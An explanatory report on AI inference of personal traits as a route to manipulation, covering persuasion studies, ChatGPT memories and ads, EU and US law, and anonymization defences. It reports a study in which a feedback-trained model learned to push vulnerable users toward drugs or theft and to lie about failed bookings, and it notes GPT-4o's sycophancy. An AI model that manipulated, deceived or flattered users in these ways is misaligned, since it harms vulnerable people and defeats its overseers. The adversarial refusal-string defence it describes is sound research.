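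An experiment could distinguish between the two views by comparing how well successive generations of models persuade real people when the length, speed and number of factual claims in a conversation are fixed. If newer models were still more persuasive under those limits, they would be getting better at choosing what to say. If their advantage disappeared, the older explanation, that models persuade by supplying more information, would be enough to account for it.

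Researchers could also test the loop directly by scoring sets of 10, 100 and 10,000 messages in simulations, then sending the best message from each set to real people. If the effect on people rose faster than the bell curve predicts, that would support Bostrom's argument. If it stopped rising while the simulated scores kept climbing, that would mean the search was finding messages that work only on the simulation. The test would be more informative if researchers also let an equally capable model argue the other side, and measured opinions again months later.

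## When do inferences about people become a means of manipulation?

Most of the persuasion experiments described so far measured a message's average effect on a group of people. That average can miss much of the harm that inferences make possible, because a manipulator can use an inference to do something other than make a better argument.

An online casino might target only the few people who are susceptible, such as those with a gambling problem. It might time an offer to reach someone late at night, just after they have lost money. It might exploit each customer's particular weakness, such as debt or loneliness. It might also hide its influence by paying for a recommendation that looks like neutral advice. The experiments rarely allowed any of these tactics. Most recruited ordinary adults, had the chatbot argue openly, and gave it facts such as age and political party, not fears or debts.

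### A large effect inside a near-zero average

Suppose a chatbot pitches an expensive loan to 10,000 people, of whom 200 are susceptible because they are desperate for money. Without the pitch, 5% of people in either group would take the loan. The pitch raises this to 45% among the susceptible, but it puts other people off and lowers their rate to 4.2%. The average effect in percentage points is

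0.02 × 40 + 0.98 × (−0.8) = 0.8 − 0.784 ≈ 0.02

Out of every 10,000 people, the pitch would lead 80 who are desperate to take a loan they would otherwise have avoided, and about 78 others to turn down a loan they would otherwise have taken. A lender that tested the pitch on everyone would therefore see a net gain of about two loans and might conclude that it did not work.

Inference lets the lender separate the two groups. A flag as accurate as the one in the earlier illness example would pick out 180 of the 200 susceptible people, along with 980 others. If the lender pitched only to these 1,160 people, it would gain 72 loans from the susceptible and lose about eight from the rest. The flag would make a worthless pitch profitable even though most of the people flagged were not susceptible.

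Researchers could find the effect only if they knew which people were susceptible. In an experiment with 1,000 people in each group, about 20 in each would be susceptible. Of those 20, one would take the loan in the group without the pitch, and nine would take it in the group with the pitch. In total, about 50 people in each group would take the loan.

### A model that learned whom to manipulate

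A model can learn to single out susceptible people even if nobody intends it to. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, on the approval of simulated users. In each round, the model replied to users played by a second LLM, which gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The researchers trained the model towards the replies that won approval and away from the others, then began another round with the updated model.

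The experiments used four settings in which a harmful reply could win approval, and the model learned to give such replies within a few rounds. When users in a therapy-like chat wanted to take drugs or steal, it encouraged them. When a booking tool failed without the user seeing it, the model claimed the booking had succeeded or tried to talk the user out of the trip. It left out the risks when users asked whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, and it agreed with political views, however extreme. Larger models from Google's Gemma-2 family also learned harmful behaviour.

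In those tests, every simulated user rewarded harmful replies. Williams and colleagues then changed the therapy setting so that only some users did. Those users had backgrounds suggesting that they were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot, while the others seemed independent. Even when only 2% of users rewarded harmful replies, the model learned to encourage those users' bad habits while giving nearly everyone else sound advice. The result held when the descriptions did not call anyone gullible.

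This is an example of population-level inference. The model learned from earlier users which descriptions went with approval of harmful replies, then applied the pattern to new users. It learned to treat vulnerable people differently because doing so earned the most approval, without being instructed to look for them.

To estimate roughly when that would happen, suppose susceptible users approve of the harmful reply and reject the sound one, and everyone else does the opposite. The harmful reply then earns more approval only if the user is more than 50% likely to be susceptible. In the earlier illness example, one clue left the probability well below 50%, but two independent clues raised it to 62%. A small susceptible group is therefore protected mainly by the model's uncertainty about who belongs to it, and that uncertainty shrinks if the model infers traits better or knows more about each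 user.

The experiment probably made the clues clearer than real users would, since one LLM wrote the users' characters to the researchers' specifications and another gave feedback that fit those characters. Williams and colleagues concede that their simulated feedback does not represent most real users, but argue that it only has to resemble the feedback of a small minority. They also tried training over conversations of up to ten steps, where they might have expected more elaborate manipulation, but the training was too unstable to produce it.

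Ordinary precautions worked poorly. In the therapy setting, harmful behaviour barely decreased even when standard safety examples made up as much as 75% of the training data, though the model's scores on safety tests improved. Using another LLM to remove harmful conversations from the training data helped more. But in the booking setting, instead of lying about bookings, the model learned to steer users away from making them, which is harder to notice. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often failed to detect the problem, and when only 2% of users were susceptible, the trained model scored no worse than the original.

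The researchers also read the reasoning that one model wrote before replying. This reasoning almost always justified harmful replies as good for the user, sometimes by misreading the user's situation. Such reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer, but the finding makes a model's stated concern for someone's welfare poor evidence that it is helping them.

### Feedback from real people

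Part of this has since happened with a deployed system. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it made the model flatter users excessively. OpenAI later said that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this had probably weakened the signals that kept flattery in check. Williams and colleagues also cite a study by Wen and colleagues in which training on human approval led models to convince real evaluators that wrong answers were right.

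Neither case singled out vulnerable people. GPT-4o flattered users in general, which is partly why so many of them noticed. The models in the other study had no information about individual evaluators, so they could learn only tricks that worked on most of them. A deployed chatbot, however, often has a great deal of information about its user.

### What ChatGPT remembers

ChatGPT keeps notes on its users, called memories, and draws on them in later conversations. In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) obtained the ChatGPT archives of 80 people, mostly in the United States and Europe, who had used their legal right to a copy of their data. Sixty-five of the archives contained memories, 2,050 in all. The researchers searched the message before each memory for words such as "remember" or "save", and found a request to store information in only 4% of cases. ChatGPT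 had created the other 96% without being asked, which OpenAI had stated in its documentation might happen.

GPT-4o classified 52% of the memories as describing something psychological, most often what the person wanted. It classified 28% as containing personal data as European law defines it, and the two groups overlap. Health information appeared in the memories of 35% of participants, although OpenAI's policy was not to store sensitive facts unless asked. The psychological figure is more reliable than the personal data figure, because human annotators agreed with GPT-4o 93% of the time on psychological content and 74% on personal data.

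One memory recorded a fear of failure in career decisions, and another that the user sometimes felt lonely despite having friends and family. A third recorded that the user relied heavily on ChatGPT's advice because of money problems and limited access to doctors, which is close to the description of the users whom Williams and colleagues' model learned to exploit. Nothing in the study suggests that ChatGPT used these memories against anyone, but a manipulator could use them to choose which weakness to exploit.

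Judged against a user's whole history, 77% of the memories repeated or paraphrased what the user had said, 14% were logical inferences, and 9% had little or no support. When one person asked for bands like Nirvana, ChatGPT saved a memory that the user liked Nirvana. Although most memories record what users disclosed, a model can use them to infer other traits.

*Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (Zaman and Hoque, 2026) found almost the same share of unrequested memories, 95%, among 7,051 entries from users in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. By an LLM's count, 135 entries, about 2%, concerned stigmatized topics such as mental health or drug use. ChatGPT also tended to record passing complaints as lasting traits. For instance, it recorded a question about a cough as a persistent condition. Such a note could still mark someone as ill long after they had recovered.

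Both studies cover an older system that wrote memories during the conversation. According to OpenAI's *Dreaming*, the company began replacing it in 2026 with one that builds a profile of the user in the background from many past chats. Users can read and correct a summary of that profile. The change matters because chats contain much more personal information than the old memories did. In the study of 80 users, GPT-4o found something personal in 12,784 of the 20,921 messages that had not produced a memory.

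### Choosing the moment

A chatbot's memory that someone was lonely may be out of date, whereas a live signal such as heart rate could show how they feel now. The virtual reality experiment by Wei and colleagues in November 2026 is a small test of this. The chatbot that secretly received people's heart rate and pupil size was also instructed to adapt to their state, so the instructions alone might have made it more persuasive.

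A preliminary test makes that explanation less likely. Four judges compared replies that a model had written with and without the signals and the instructions. They saw signs of adaptation to emotion in over 99% of judgements when the model had both, 15% when it had only the instructions, and 3% when it had only the signals. The instructions alone therefore rarely produced visible adaptation. But the judges did not assess whether the model had read the emotion correctly. A raised heart rate can mean interest as easily as distress, so the study does not show that a chatbot can find the moment when someone is easiest to exploit.

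Halfway through, the researchers told participants about the sensing. The chatbot's advantage in rated persuasiveness then fell from 1.42 points to 0.33. Its advantage in changing opinions showed no clear drop, but a study of 24 people could easily have missed one. Participants always learned of the sensing at the same point, so tiredness or boredom might also account for the lower ratings. If the result holds up, disclosure could make people find a chatbot less persuasive without making them much harder to influence.

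### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and other unrelated subjects. These claims were easy to notice. A more worrying possibility is that a company could steer opinion so gently that nobody notices. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested this in ordinary use.

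The researchers built their own chatbot and recruited 3,160 registered American voters, who spent four weeks getting used to it. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against each person's view on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally. Everyone else used a normal chatbot. At the end, some people in the normal-chatbot group had a single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

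| | Covert, eight weeks | Open, one conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in opinion (standard deviations) | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Change in a hypothetical vote (percentage points) | 1 | 21 |
| 95% confidence interval for the vote | −1.6 to 3.7 | 16.9 to 24.9 |

Covert persuasion failed partly because the chatbot had few opportunities to attempt it. It mentioned basic income in only 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the group never saw the subject mentioned, even though the researchers chose a subject that could come up in many ways and later added features that encouraged talk about the economy. Other subjects would have been even harder to raise, since abortion came up in 0.04% of conversations and immigration in 0.3%.

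The arguments also had little effect when people did encounter them. People whose earlier chats offered the most openings had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as those whose chats offered the fewest, but did not change their minds more. A typical covert conversation contained 54 words about basic income, compared with 212 in the open one, which fits the earlier evidence that chatbots persuade by supplying a lot of information. Some of the difference in effect may be due to fading, because the researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately. But even among people who had an opening in the last day, the covert effect was less than a third of the open one.

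The covert group was also slightly more likely than the comparison group to think the chatbot was trying to persuade them, so the influence was not completely hidden. They were slightly less willing to keep using the chatbot, so a company that pushed harder would risk losing more users.

This is good evidence that quietly changing a chatbot's instructions does little to shift a whole population's opinion on a policy, but it is much weaker evidence about vulnerable people. The chatbot did not pick out susceptible people, wait for a bad moment or play on their fears. Velez and colleagues compared people by AI use, trust and strength of opinion but not, in their main analyses, by loneliness or distress. The effect was larger among people who trusted the chatbot, at 0.060 standard deviations compared with 0.021, though the difference could be due to chance. Even if every member of a group making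 up 2% of participants had switched sides while nobody else moved, the vote would have shifted by only two points, which is well within the margin of error.

The result also may not apply to other kinds of influence. A brief remark is a poor way to change someone's view of a government programme, but it may be enough to sell a product to someone who has just asked what to buy. The customer's question also gives the chatbot an opening that would otherwise be rare. Velez and colleagues relied on instructions alone, whereas a company could train a model to persuade.

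### Advertisements in the conversation

OpenAI now sells access to such moments through advertisements in ChatGPT, which it introduced in early 2026 for users of its free and cheapest paid plans. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*, by October more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns, and ads were available in 89 countries. More than 1.2 billion people use ChatGPT each week, though not all of them see ads.

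*OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (EconoTimes, 2026) describes a language model that reads the conversation and nominates advertisements that might suit it. The model interprets what the user wants over several turns, not just from the latest message, according to *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026). If personalization is on, OpenAI may also use signals from past chats and memories. Users can turn personalization off, but the current conversation can still be used to select advertisements. In the European Union, OpenAI's privacy policy requires consent for personalized advertisements, but general ones can use the current chat without it, according to *ChatGPT-Werbung* (Cornelißen, 2026).

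Cox (2026) found in *How ChatGPT Targets Ads To You Based On Your Prompts* that advertisers can also upload lists of email addresses or phone numbers. A spokesperson quoted in Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Ad Targeting by Email and Phone Number* (2026) said an advertiser needs at least 25,000 matches to target the people on a list. This minimum stops advertisers from targeting one person, but they can still upload a long list of people they believe to be in debt.

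OpenAI labels the advertisements, shows them separately from ChatGPT's answers, and promises that they do not influence those answers. According to Search Engine Land, it gives advertisers only totals, such as the number of clicks, and not what anyone wrote. These rules address hidden influence and disclosure, but they do less about who sees an advertisement and when. OpenAI's system could show an advertisement to people whose conversations suggest they are desperate, without the advertiser knowing who they are. This gap became more serious in August 2026, when, *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* (Southern, 2026) reports, OpenAI began to allow some advertisements for health and financial products. If OpenAI trains the model that selects advertisements on clicks, the training will create the same incentive as it did for the model that learned to please 2% of its users.

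According to OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI*, the company is also testing "Sponsored Agents", chatbots sponsored by a business that users can talk to after clicking on its advertisement. In the eight-week experiment, open conversations were powerful, but people rarely started them. An advertisement that leads into a conversation could remove that obstacle, at least for products.

### When adapting to a person helps them

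An AI system can use the same inference to protect or exploit someone. Suppose a user asks a chatbot about taking out a loan, and it infers from her late, muddled messages that she is exhausted. It could explain the costs in simpler terms and suggest that she decide in the morning, or it could tell her that the offer ends at midnight. Both replies adapt to her tiredness, but the first helps her judge the loan. The deadline works because she is too tired to judge it, so it is manipulative under the definition used earlier.

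OpenAI uses inference protectively when it withholds advertisements from accounts that it predicts belong to people under 18. An adult wrongly placed in that group only misses some advertisements. A company selling to impulsive teenagers could use the same prediction to find its best customers.

Whether the user asked for the adaptation also matters. Wei and colleagues cite systems that use heart rate and similar signals to coach people through stress or fatigue. Someone who chooses such a coach wants it to notice when they are struggling, but the participants in Wei and colleagues' own study had not asked a debating opponent to watch their pupils. Still, a request does not by itself rule out manipulation. The simulated therapy users wanted encouragement to take drugs and gave a thumbs-up when they got it, though they would probably have wanted something different a week later.

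It also helps to ask whether the method would still work if the person knew about it. A savings app that sends a reminder on payday, because people are likelier to save then, works just as well if it explains the timing. A lender would probably lose the sale if it told the customer it had chosen midnight because they were tired. But some manipulation works even when the person knows about it, as the baby advertisements aimed at Zaire did.

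It is harder to judge whether a chatbot is being manipulative when it responds to a user's loneliness. A chatbot that remembers that a user is lonely could be warmer with him, and he might be glad of it. It could also encourage him to call a friend, which might help him more but would end the conversation sooner. If the company trains the chatbot on approval or time spent, training will tend to favor the warm reply even when the phone call would have done him more good, and no single conversation would look manipulative. To find out whether the chatbot is helping, the company would have to follow users like him for months and see whether they spent more time with other people or only more time chatting with it.

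## What does the law say about inferred traits and their use?

European and American laws restrict what a company may do with an inferred trait, but they rarely apply to the trained model that makes the inference possible.

Suppose a company that sells an expensive wellness subscription uses an LLM to analyze public social media posts. The model estimates a 60% chance that a woman called Nora is depressed, though she has never mentioned depression. The company pays the social network to show her an advertisement at two in the morning, just after she posts that she can't sleep.

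### Is the guess personal data?

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to personal data, meaning any information relating to an identified or identifiable person, and this can include a guess about someone. In *Nowak* (2017), a case about a trainee accountant's exam, the EU's highest court held that the definition covers opinions and assessments as well as facts, so the examiner's comments were the candidate's personal data. A note that Nora is probably depressed is likewise an assessment of her.

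Her posts are personal data too if the company can identify her. The Court of Justice of the EU's *EDPS v SRB (Concept of personal data)* (2025) summarizes a ruling about comments that an EU agency collected from former shareholders and creditors of a failed Spanish bank. The agency passed some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte with codes in place of names. The judges held that a personal opinion is necessarily linked to its author. They also held that coded data are not always personal data for the recipient, who may have no realistic way to identify the people behind the codes.

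If Nora posts under a pseudonym, the company could therefore argue that it does not know who she is. Verfassungsblog's *The Omnibus Package of the EU Commission* (2025), an article by the legal scholar Hannah Ruschemeier, says that in an earlier case the Court treated identification as unlikely when it was illegal or would take disproportionate time, cost and labour. LLMs weaken the company's argument by making identification cheap, as the earlier Hacker News test showed. The company also doesn't need Nora's name, because a persistent identifier can let a company single someone out and act on what it knows about them, as the National Law Review points out.

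### Is it sensitive data?

Article 9 of the GDPR bans processing data about health, sexual orientation, political opinions and several other traits, with narrow exceptions. Nora did not disclose a diagnosis, so the ban protects her only if it also covers inferred traits.

In 2022, the Court of Justice of the EU held in case C-184/20 that publishing data from which readers can deduce a person's sexual orientation counts as processing sensitive data. A Lithuanian law required heads of publicly funded bodies to declare their private interests, and an ethics commission published the declarations online. Some of the published information named spouses or partners, so readers could deduce an official's sexual orientation. Article 9 of the GDPR refers to data "revealing" political opinions but "concerning" health. The Court decided that this difference in wording does not mean health data need a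 more direct link to the trait, partly because the GDPR elsewhere defines health data as data that "reveal" a person's health status.

A partner's name leaves little doubt about sexual orientation, whereas the company is only 60% sure about Nora. Two other rulings suggest that this lower certainty makes no difference. In *Lindenapotheke* (2024), the Court treated online orders for pharmacy medicines as health data even though it was only probable that the customers were buying for themselves. In *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (2023), it held that the ban applies whether or not the revealed information is correct. The guess about Nora is therefore probably sensitive data even if she is well.

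Article 9 exempts data that a person has manifestly made public, but Nora publicly posted a complaint about sleep, not a diagnosis. In *Schrems v Meta* (2024), the Court held that a man's mention of his sexual orientation at a public event did not allow Facebook to use other data about his orientation for advertising. The company's only realistic exception is explicit consent, which it never sought. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2025) advises companies that infer sensitive data to find a valid exception or avoid the processing altogether.

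A rule this broad is hard to apply consistently. Ruschemeier observes that a few data points are now enough to attribute a sensitive trait to someone, and that it makes little sense to treat a food delivery to a psychiatric hospital like the health profiles that Google or Meta can build. The Court has not clearly distinguished the two. Nora's case is easier because the company was looking for depression.

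### What can Nora do about it?

The GDPR gives Nora a right to a copy of the data a company holds about her, which should include the guess. She can also object to direct marketing without giving a reason, and the company must then stop using her data for it, including for related profiling. But she has to know which company to ask. The company should have told her that it had collected her posts, normally within a month. If it didn't, she sees only an advertisement for a wellness subscription. And if the company's software computes the score when she opens the app and discards it immediately afterward, the company may have no score to show her.

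Nora's right to have inaccurate data corrected is weaker still. Guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities adopted in 2018 give the example of a medical practice whose computer puts a patient in a group likely to develop heart disease. If he never develops it, the profile was not necessarily inaccurate, because it only recorded a higher likelihood. He may add a statement of his own to the file. Similarly, if 60 of every 100 people who write like Nora are depressed, her score is accurate even if she can show that she is not. To prove the figure wrong, she would need data about other people who write like her.

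The GDPR also restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects. According to the European Data Protection Board (EDPB, 2025), which brings together the national authorities, a company cannot avoid this rule by having an employee approve whatever the algorithm recommends. Most advertisements do not affect people significantly enough for the rule to apply. But the 2018 guidelines say that using a person's known vulnerabilities can make an advertisement's effect significant, and mention people in financial difficulty who keep seeing advertisements for high-interest loans. Nora could argue that an advertisement aimed at her depression is a similar case.

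### The advertisement

The Digital Services Act prohibits the social network, like other online platforms, from showing her advertisements based on profiling that uses the GDPR's sensitive categories of data. Explicit consent does not lift this ban under the EDPB's guidelines, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons' *‘Rigid’ guidelines impact online platform advertising*. The Maltese law firm GVZH cites one of the EDPB's examples, an advertisement based on religious beliefs inferred from location data. Depression inferred from posts appears to be the same kind of case. The EDPB adopted the final version of the guidelines in September 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert.

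This is the clearest rule against what happened to Nora, but it applies only to platforms. The company could email her instead, or it could make the inference itself and give the network a list of accounts to reach. The network might not know what the people on the list had in common. The rule also may not cover chatbots, because the Act defines an online platform as a service that stores information for its users and spreads it to the public, and a private conversation doesn't clearly fit that definition.

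The Act also requires platforms to explain the main reasons a person is seeing each advertisement, alongside the advertisement itself. GVZH notes that the platform will already have processed the data by the time the explanation appears.

### The bans on manipulation

The EU's AI Act has prohibited some uses of AI since February 2025, whatever data they rely on. One ban covers subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. Another covers exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation. Both apply only if the system materially distorts someone's behaviour and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

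Nora's case may not meet several of these conditions. A subscription she can cancel next month is probably not a significant harm, though a ruinous loan could be. Long-term depression can count as a disability, but a few weeks of low mood would not, and loneliness is not on the list. A regulator would also have to show that the advertisement distorted behaviour. This might not be visible in the company's own sales figures because, as in the earlier loan example, a large effect on a few people can barely change the average.

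In its 2025 guidelines, the European Commission accepts that personalized advertising is not manipulative in itself. As an example of exploitation, it describes targeting people in severe financial difficulty with predatory financial products. The bans cover a system's effects as well as its objectives, so a company cannot defend itself just by denying that it intended to manipulate people. The guidelines also mention systems that learn manipulative techniques from human feedback, as Williams and colleagues' model did.

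The Act separately bans systems that use biometric data, such as faces or voices, to sort individuals by race, political opinions, trade union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation. Health is not on that list, and the text of a post is not biometric data, so this ban does not help Nora.

The EU's 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices might restrict how traders use inferred traits. Courts applying it must consider whether a trader knowingly exploited a misfortune grave enough to impair the customer's judgment. The pressure must have been likely to lead to a purchase the customer would not otherwise have made, but it need not have caused significant harm. It is unclear whether a trader "knows" about a customer's depression if its model assigns that a 60% probability.

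### The Digital Omnibus

Inferred traits nearly lost their special protection in 2025. A draft of the Digital Omnibus, the European Commission's package to simplify EU digital law, leaked that November. It limited the sensitive categories to data that directly reveal a trait, which Ruschemeier warned would exclude inferences by AI systems. The Ada Lovelace Institute (2025), a British research institute, gave the example of a courier company that tracks its employees' phones and infers that one of them is ill from regular lunchtime visits to a health clinic. Under the draft, that inference would have lost its special protection, and the employer could have kept it on record for decisions about promotion.

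Mondaq reports that the Commission removed this change before publishing the proposal. Newman (2025), in *EDPB chair relieved changes to sensitive data scope dropped from GDPR amendments*, quotes the EDPB's chair, Anu Talus, as saying she was "quite relieved". But the Commission kept another change, under which data would count as personal only for an organization that could itself identify the person. A company that knew Nora only by an advertising number might then have claimed that the GDPR did not apply to it.

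The member states rejected that change in their negotiating position, which the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced on 21 October 2026. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that they would keep the current definition of personal data. They would also allow developers to train AI on sensitive data, subject to safeguards.

The campaign group noyb's *AI* (2026) criticizes another part of the position, which it reads as making almost any use of personal data lawful "in the context of AI". On that reading, the company could claim a legitimate interest in running Nora's posts through its model. This is a campaigner's interpretation, and the position keeps a right to object. Even with a legitimate interest, the company would need a separate exception under Article 9 for sensitive data.

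None of these changes is law yet. Final negotiations cannot begin until the European Parliament agrees its own position, and the Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv reported in *Digital Omnibus* (December 2026) that the Parliament had paused its talks because its largest party group was divided. For now, the rulings on indirectly revealed traits still apply. A separate bill to simplify the AI Act has moved faster. Two parliamentary committees backed a deal on it in June, according to Agence Europe's *Provisional agreement on ‘digital omnibus’ gets green light* (2026).

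### The United States

The United States has no general federal privacy law, so Nora's rights there would depend on her state. California's law explicitly counts inferences as personal information when a business uses them to build a profile of someone's characteristics, such as their "psychological trends" or predispositions. In a 2022 opinion, the state's Attorney General concluded that people who ask what a business knows about them are entitled to see inferences it generated internally, even those it drew from public information. The business does not have to reveal the algorithm it used to make them.

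Nora can see the guess, but she can't necessarily have it deleted. California's right to deletion covers information that a business collected from the consumer, and the company produced this guess itself. She can ask for a correction, but disputing a probability would be as hard as it is in Europe.

Washington State's My Health My Data Act (2023) comes closer to her case. It requires consent for many uses of health data, including health information that a company infers from other data with machine learning. Since July 2026, Connecticut residents have had a right to see inferences about them. But both states exclude publicly available information from their definitions of personal data, and a company could argue that this exempts inferences from public posts.

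California's law on companion chatbots, in force since January 2026, requires operators to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. In practice, this means operators have to infer distress before they can respond to it. The law does not generally restrict what a chatbot may infer.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions. In 2023, the FTC obtained $7.8 million from the online therapy company BetterHelp, which it accused of sharing users' health information with advertisers after promising to keep it private. The company in Nora's case made her no promise, so the FTC would probably have to show unfairness. Unfairness requires a substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed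 by benefits to consumers or competition.

Nora can hardly avoid an inference she doesn't know about. Substantial injury is harder to prove, though the FTC may count small harms to many people as substantial. In a 2024 case against the data broker Gravy Analytics, the FTC treated the sale of sensitive traits inferred from people's locations as unfair. But the FTC chooses its own cases, and Nora cannot sue under the same law if it does nothing.

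### The model that remains

Suppose Nora wins, and the company deletes her posts and her score. It still has the same model, which can score her again from another of her posts, although the company would break the law by doing so.

Data protection rights apply to personal data, and a general relation between writing style and depression is not data about anyone in particular. In a 2024 opinion, the European Data Protection Board said that a model trained on personal data may count as anonymous if the chance of extracting that data from it is insignificant. A developer who prevents memorization, perhaps with the help of differential privacy, could therefore take the model outside the GDPR without making it worse at inferring depression.

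If the model does contain personal data, the rights over that data belong to the people in the reference population, who may not include Nora. Deleting some of their records usually would not remove the pattern.

Regulators can sometimes order a company to delete a model. In 2021, the FTC required the photo app Everalbum, which had misled users about its facial recognition feature, to delete the facial recognition models it had built with their photos. The order depended on how Everalbum had obtained and used the photos. If the company in Nora's case had trained its model on data from willing volunteers, that ground for deletion would not apply, even though the model would affect her in the same way.

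### A right to reasonable inferences

Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt argue in *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2019) that European law protects the data people provide much better than the conclusions others draw from that data. They cite a 2014 case in which the Court of Justice held that the legal analysis in an immigration file was not itself the applicant's personal data. They propose a new right for high-risk inferences, those that invade privacy or damage reputations and are hard to verify.

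Before making such an inference, a company would have to explain why the data are an acceptable basis for it, why the inference is relevant and acceptable for the intended use, and whether the data and method are accurate and statistically reliable. The person could challenge the inference afterwards. In Nora's case, the company would have to justify treating posts about sleep as signs of depression and using the result to sell subscriptions. She could argue that this purpose is unacceptable even if the 60% is correct, which the right to correction does not let her do.

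Requiring statistical reliability would protect her less. An advertiser could truthfully call a score reliable for choosing an audience even if it was usually wrong about individuals. Stricter accuracy requirements might also encourage companies to collect more data about people. The proposal's strength therefore lies in its judgments about what is acceptable, but companies, courts and the public are likely to disagree about those. Companies would also object to revealing trade secrets, an obstacle that Wachter and Mittelstadt recognize.

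Nora also has to find out about an inference before she can use her right to challenge it. The duty to justify inferences in advance would apply even if she never found out, but a regulator would have to check the justifications. A company that makes millions of inferences a day could not reasonably justify each one separately, so it would have to justify a whole type of inference at once.

### Purpose limits for models

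The GDPR requires organizations to collect personal data for specified purposes and restricts other uses. In *Updating Purpose Limitation for AI* (2025), Rainer Mühlhoff and Hannah Ruschemeier argue that this principle becomes ineffective once a developer has turned the data into an anonymous model, because others can reuse the model for almost anything. They propose requiring developers to state a model's purpose when they train it and prohibiting anyone from using it for another purpose.

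Suppose a hospital trains a model on patients' writing to detect depression early. Under their proposal, the wellness company could not use the model to select customers, even if it contained no patient's data and every patient had consented to the research. This restriction would protect Nora where individual rights do not, because it would apply whether or not her data helped train the model or she knew the model existed. Medical research could continue under its stated purpose.

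The proposal would be hard to enforce once a developer had published the model for anyone to download. A developer could also state a purpose as vague as "improving wellbeing", so regulators would have to decide how specific a purpose must be. A strict requirement would prevent some valuable reuse. For example, another hospital that wanted to adapt the depression model to detect dementia would need a way to get permission.

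The wellness company may not need the hospital's model, because a general-purpose LLM may have learned similar relations from ordinary text. Since the LLM's developer trained it for no single purpose, lawmakers could prohibit particular uses instead of permitting one. But a worried relative and a seller may send the same request to look for signs of depression in someone's posts.

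## Which safeguards act on the inference or on its use?

Nora's legal rights mostly depend on her finding out that a company has guessed she is depressed. Technical safeguards can work even if she never finds out. She could remove the clues from her posts before publishing. An LLM's developer could train it to refuse the company's request for such a guess, and a company that already has one could keep it out of its advertising system. The earlier a safeguard acts, the more uses it prevents, both harmful and helpful.

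### Rewriting text before anyone sees it

Commercial anonymizers blank out names and places but leave most other clues. *Language Models are Advanced Anonymizers* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that instead uses two LLMs in turn. The first tries to infer the writer's traits and explains which clues it used, and the second rewrites the passages that contain those clues. They repeat this on each new version until the first can infer nothing more or they reach a set number of rounds.

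The researchers tested this on 426 Reddit profiles from their earlier study. GPT-4 inferred 86.7% of the labelled traits from the original comments, 66.3% after Microsoft's commercial tool had masked them, and 41.6% after five rounds of rewriting by GPT-4. When GPT-4 rewrote the comments without seeing any guesses, the result was about ten points worse. Precise facts were the easiest to hide. After three rounds, GPT-4 named the right city in 1.3% of cases but the right country in 46.1%. In a separate test on synthetic texts, people found the rewritten versions much more readable than the masked ones.

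Some of the remaining guesses relied on information that a rewriter could not reasonably remove, such as the topic. When a woman was discussing shades of lipstick, GPT-4 still guessed her sex correctly from the topic alone after the rewriter had deleted every mention of it. Most people who write about lipstick are women, so she would have had to write about something else to hide her sex.

The test used GPT-4 for both the defence and the final attack, and Staab and colleagues offer no guarantee against a more capable attacker. Posts also stay online, so later models could analyse a post that is safe from today's. Each round cost under 3.5 cents per comment, so five rounds on 500 comments would have cost up to about $88.

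Rewriting can also remove what the writer wanted to say. A woman who asks for advice about returning to work after maternity leave has to reveal her sex, but not her city. Shen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *You Only Anonymize What Is Not Intent-Relevant*, built a system called IntentAnony that first identifies the purpose of a text. It then lists the clues to each trait, sets a limit on how much the text may reveal about that trait, and removes only clues the purpose does not require. The researchers compared it with the two-model method on two data sets, using the same LLM for both:

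| Version of the text | Traits inferred: questions and answers | Traits inferred: synthetic comments | Meaning kept (0 to 1), in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 65.0% | 60.7% | 1.00, 1.00 |
| Microsoft's tool | 41.1% | 49.9% | 0.79, 0.73 |
| Two-model rewriting | 36.5% | 33.4% | 0.83, 0.85 |
| IntentAnony | 35.3% | 41.0% | 0.96, 0.98 |

IntentAnony keeps more of the meaning but hides less in the synthetic comments. It also barely protects some traits. In the questions and answers, the attacker inferred income correctly 73.6% of the time before rewriting and 74.5% after. Shen and colleagues report an overall usefulness score of 0.92 for their method and 0.79 for two-model rewriting, but two-thirds of that score measures how many words the new text shares with the old, which favors methods that edit less.

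### Text that makes a model refuse

In *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs*, Yan, Liang and colleagues (2026) combined rewriting with adding a short string of characters to the end of a user's text to make an LLM refuse to infer anything from it. A program finds the string by making random changes and keeping those that raise the probability that the LLM's answer will begin with a refusal.

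Against several small open models, the combination reduced the share of traits inferred to below 5%, from around 50%. An attacker who guessed at random whenever the model refused would still have been right 13% to 16% of the time. A string optimized on three Llama models also worked on two newer ones.

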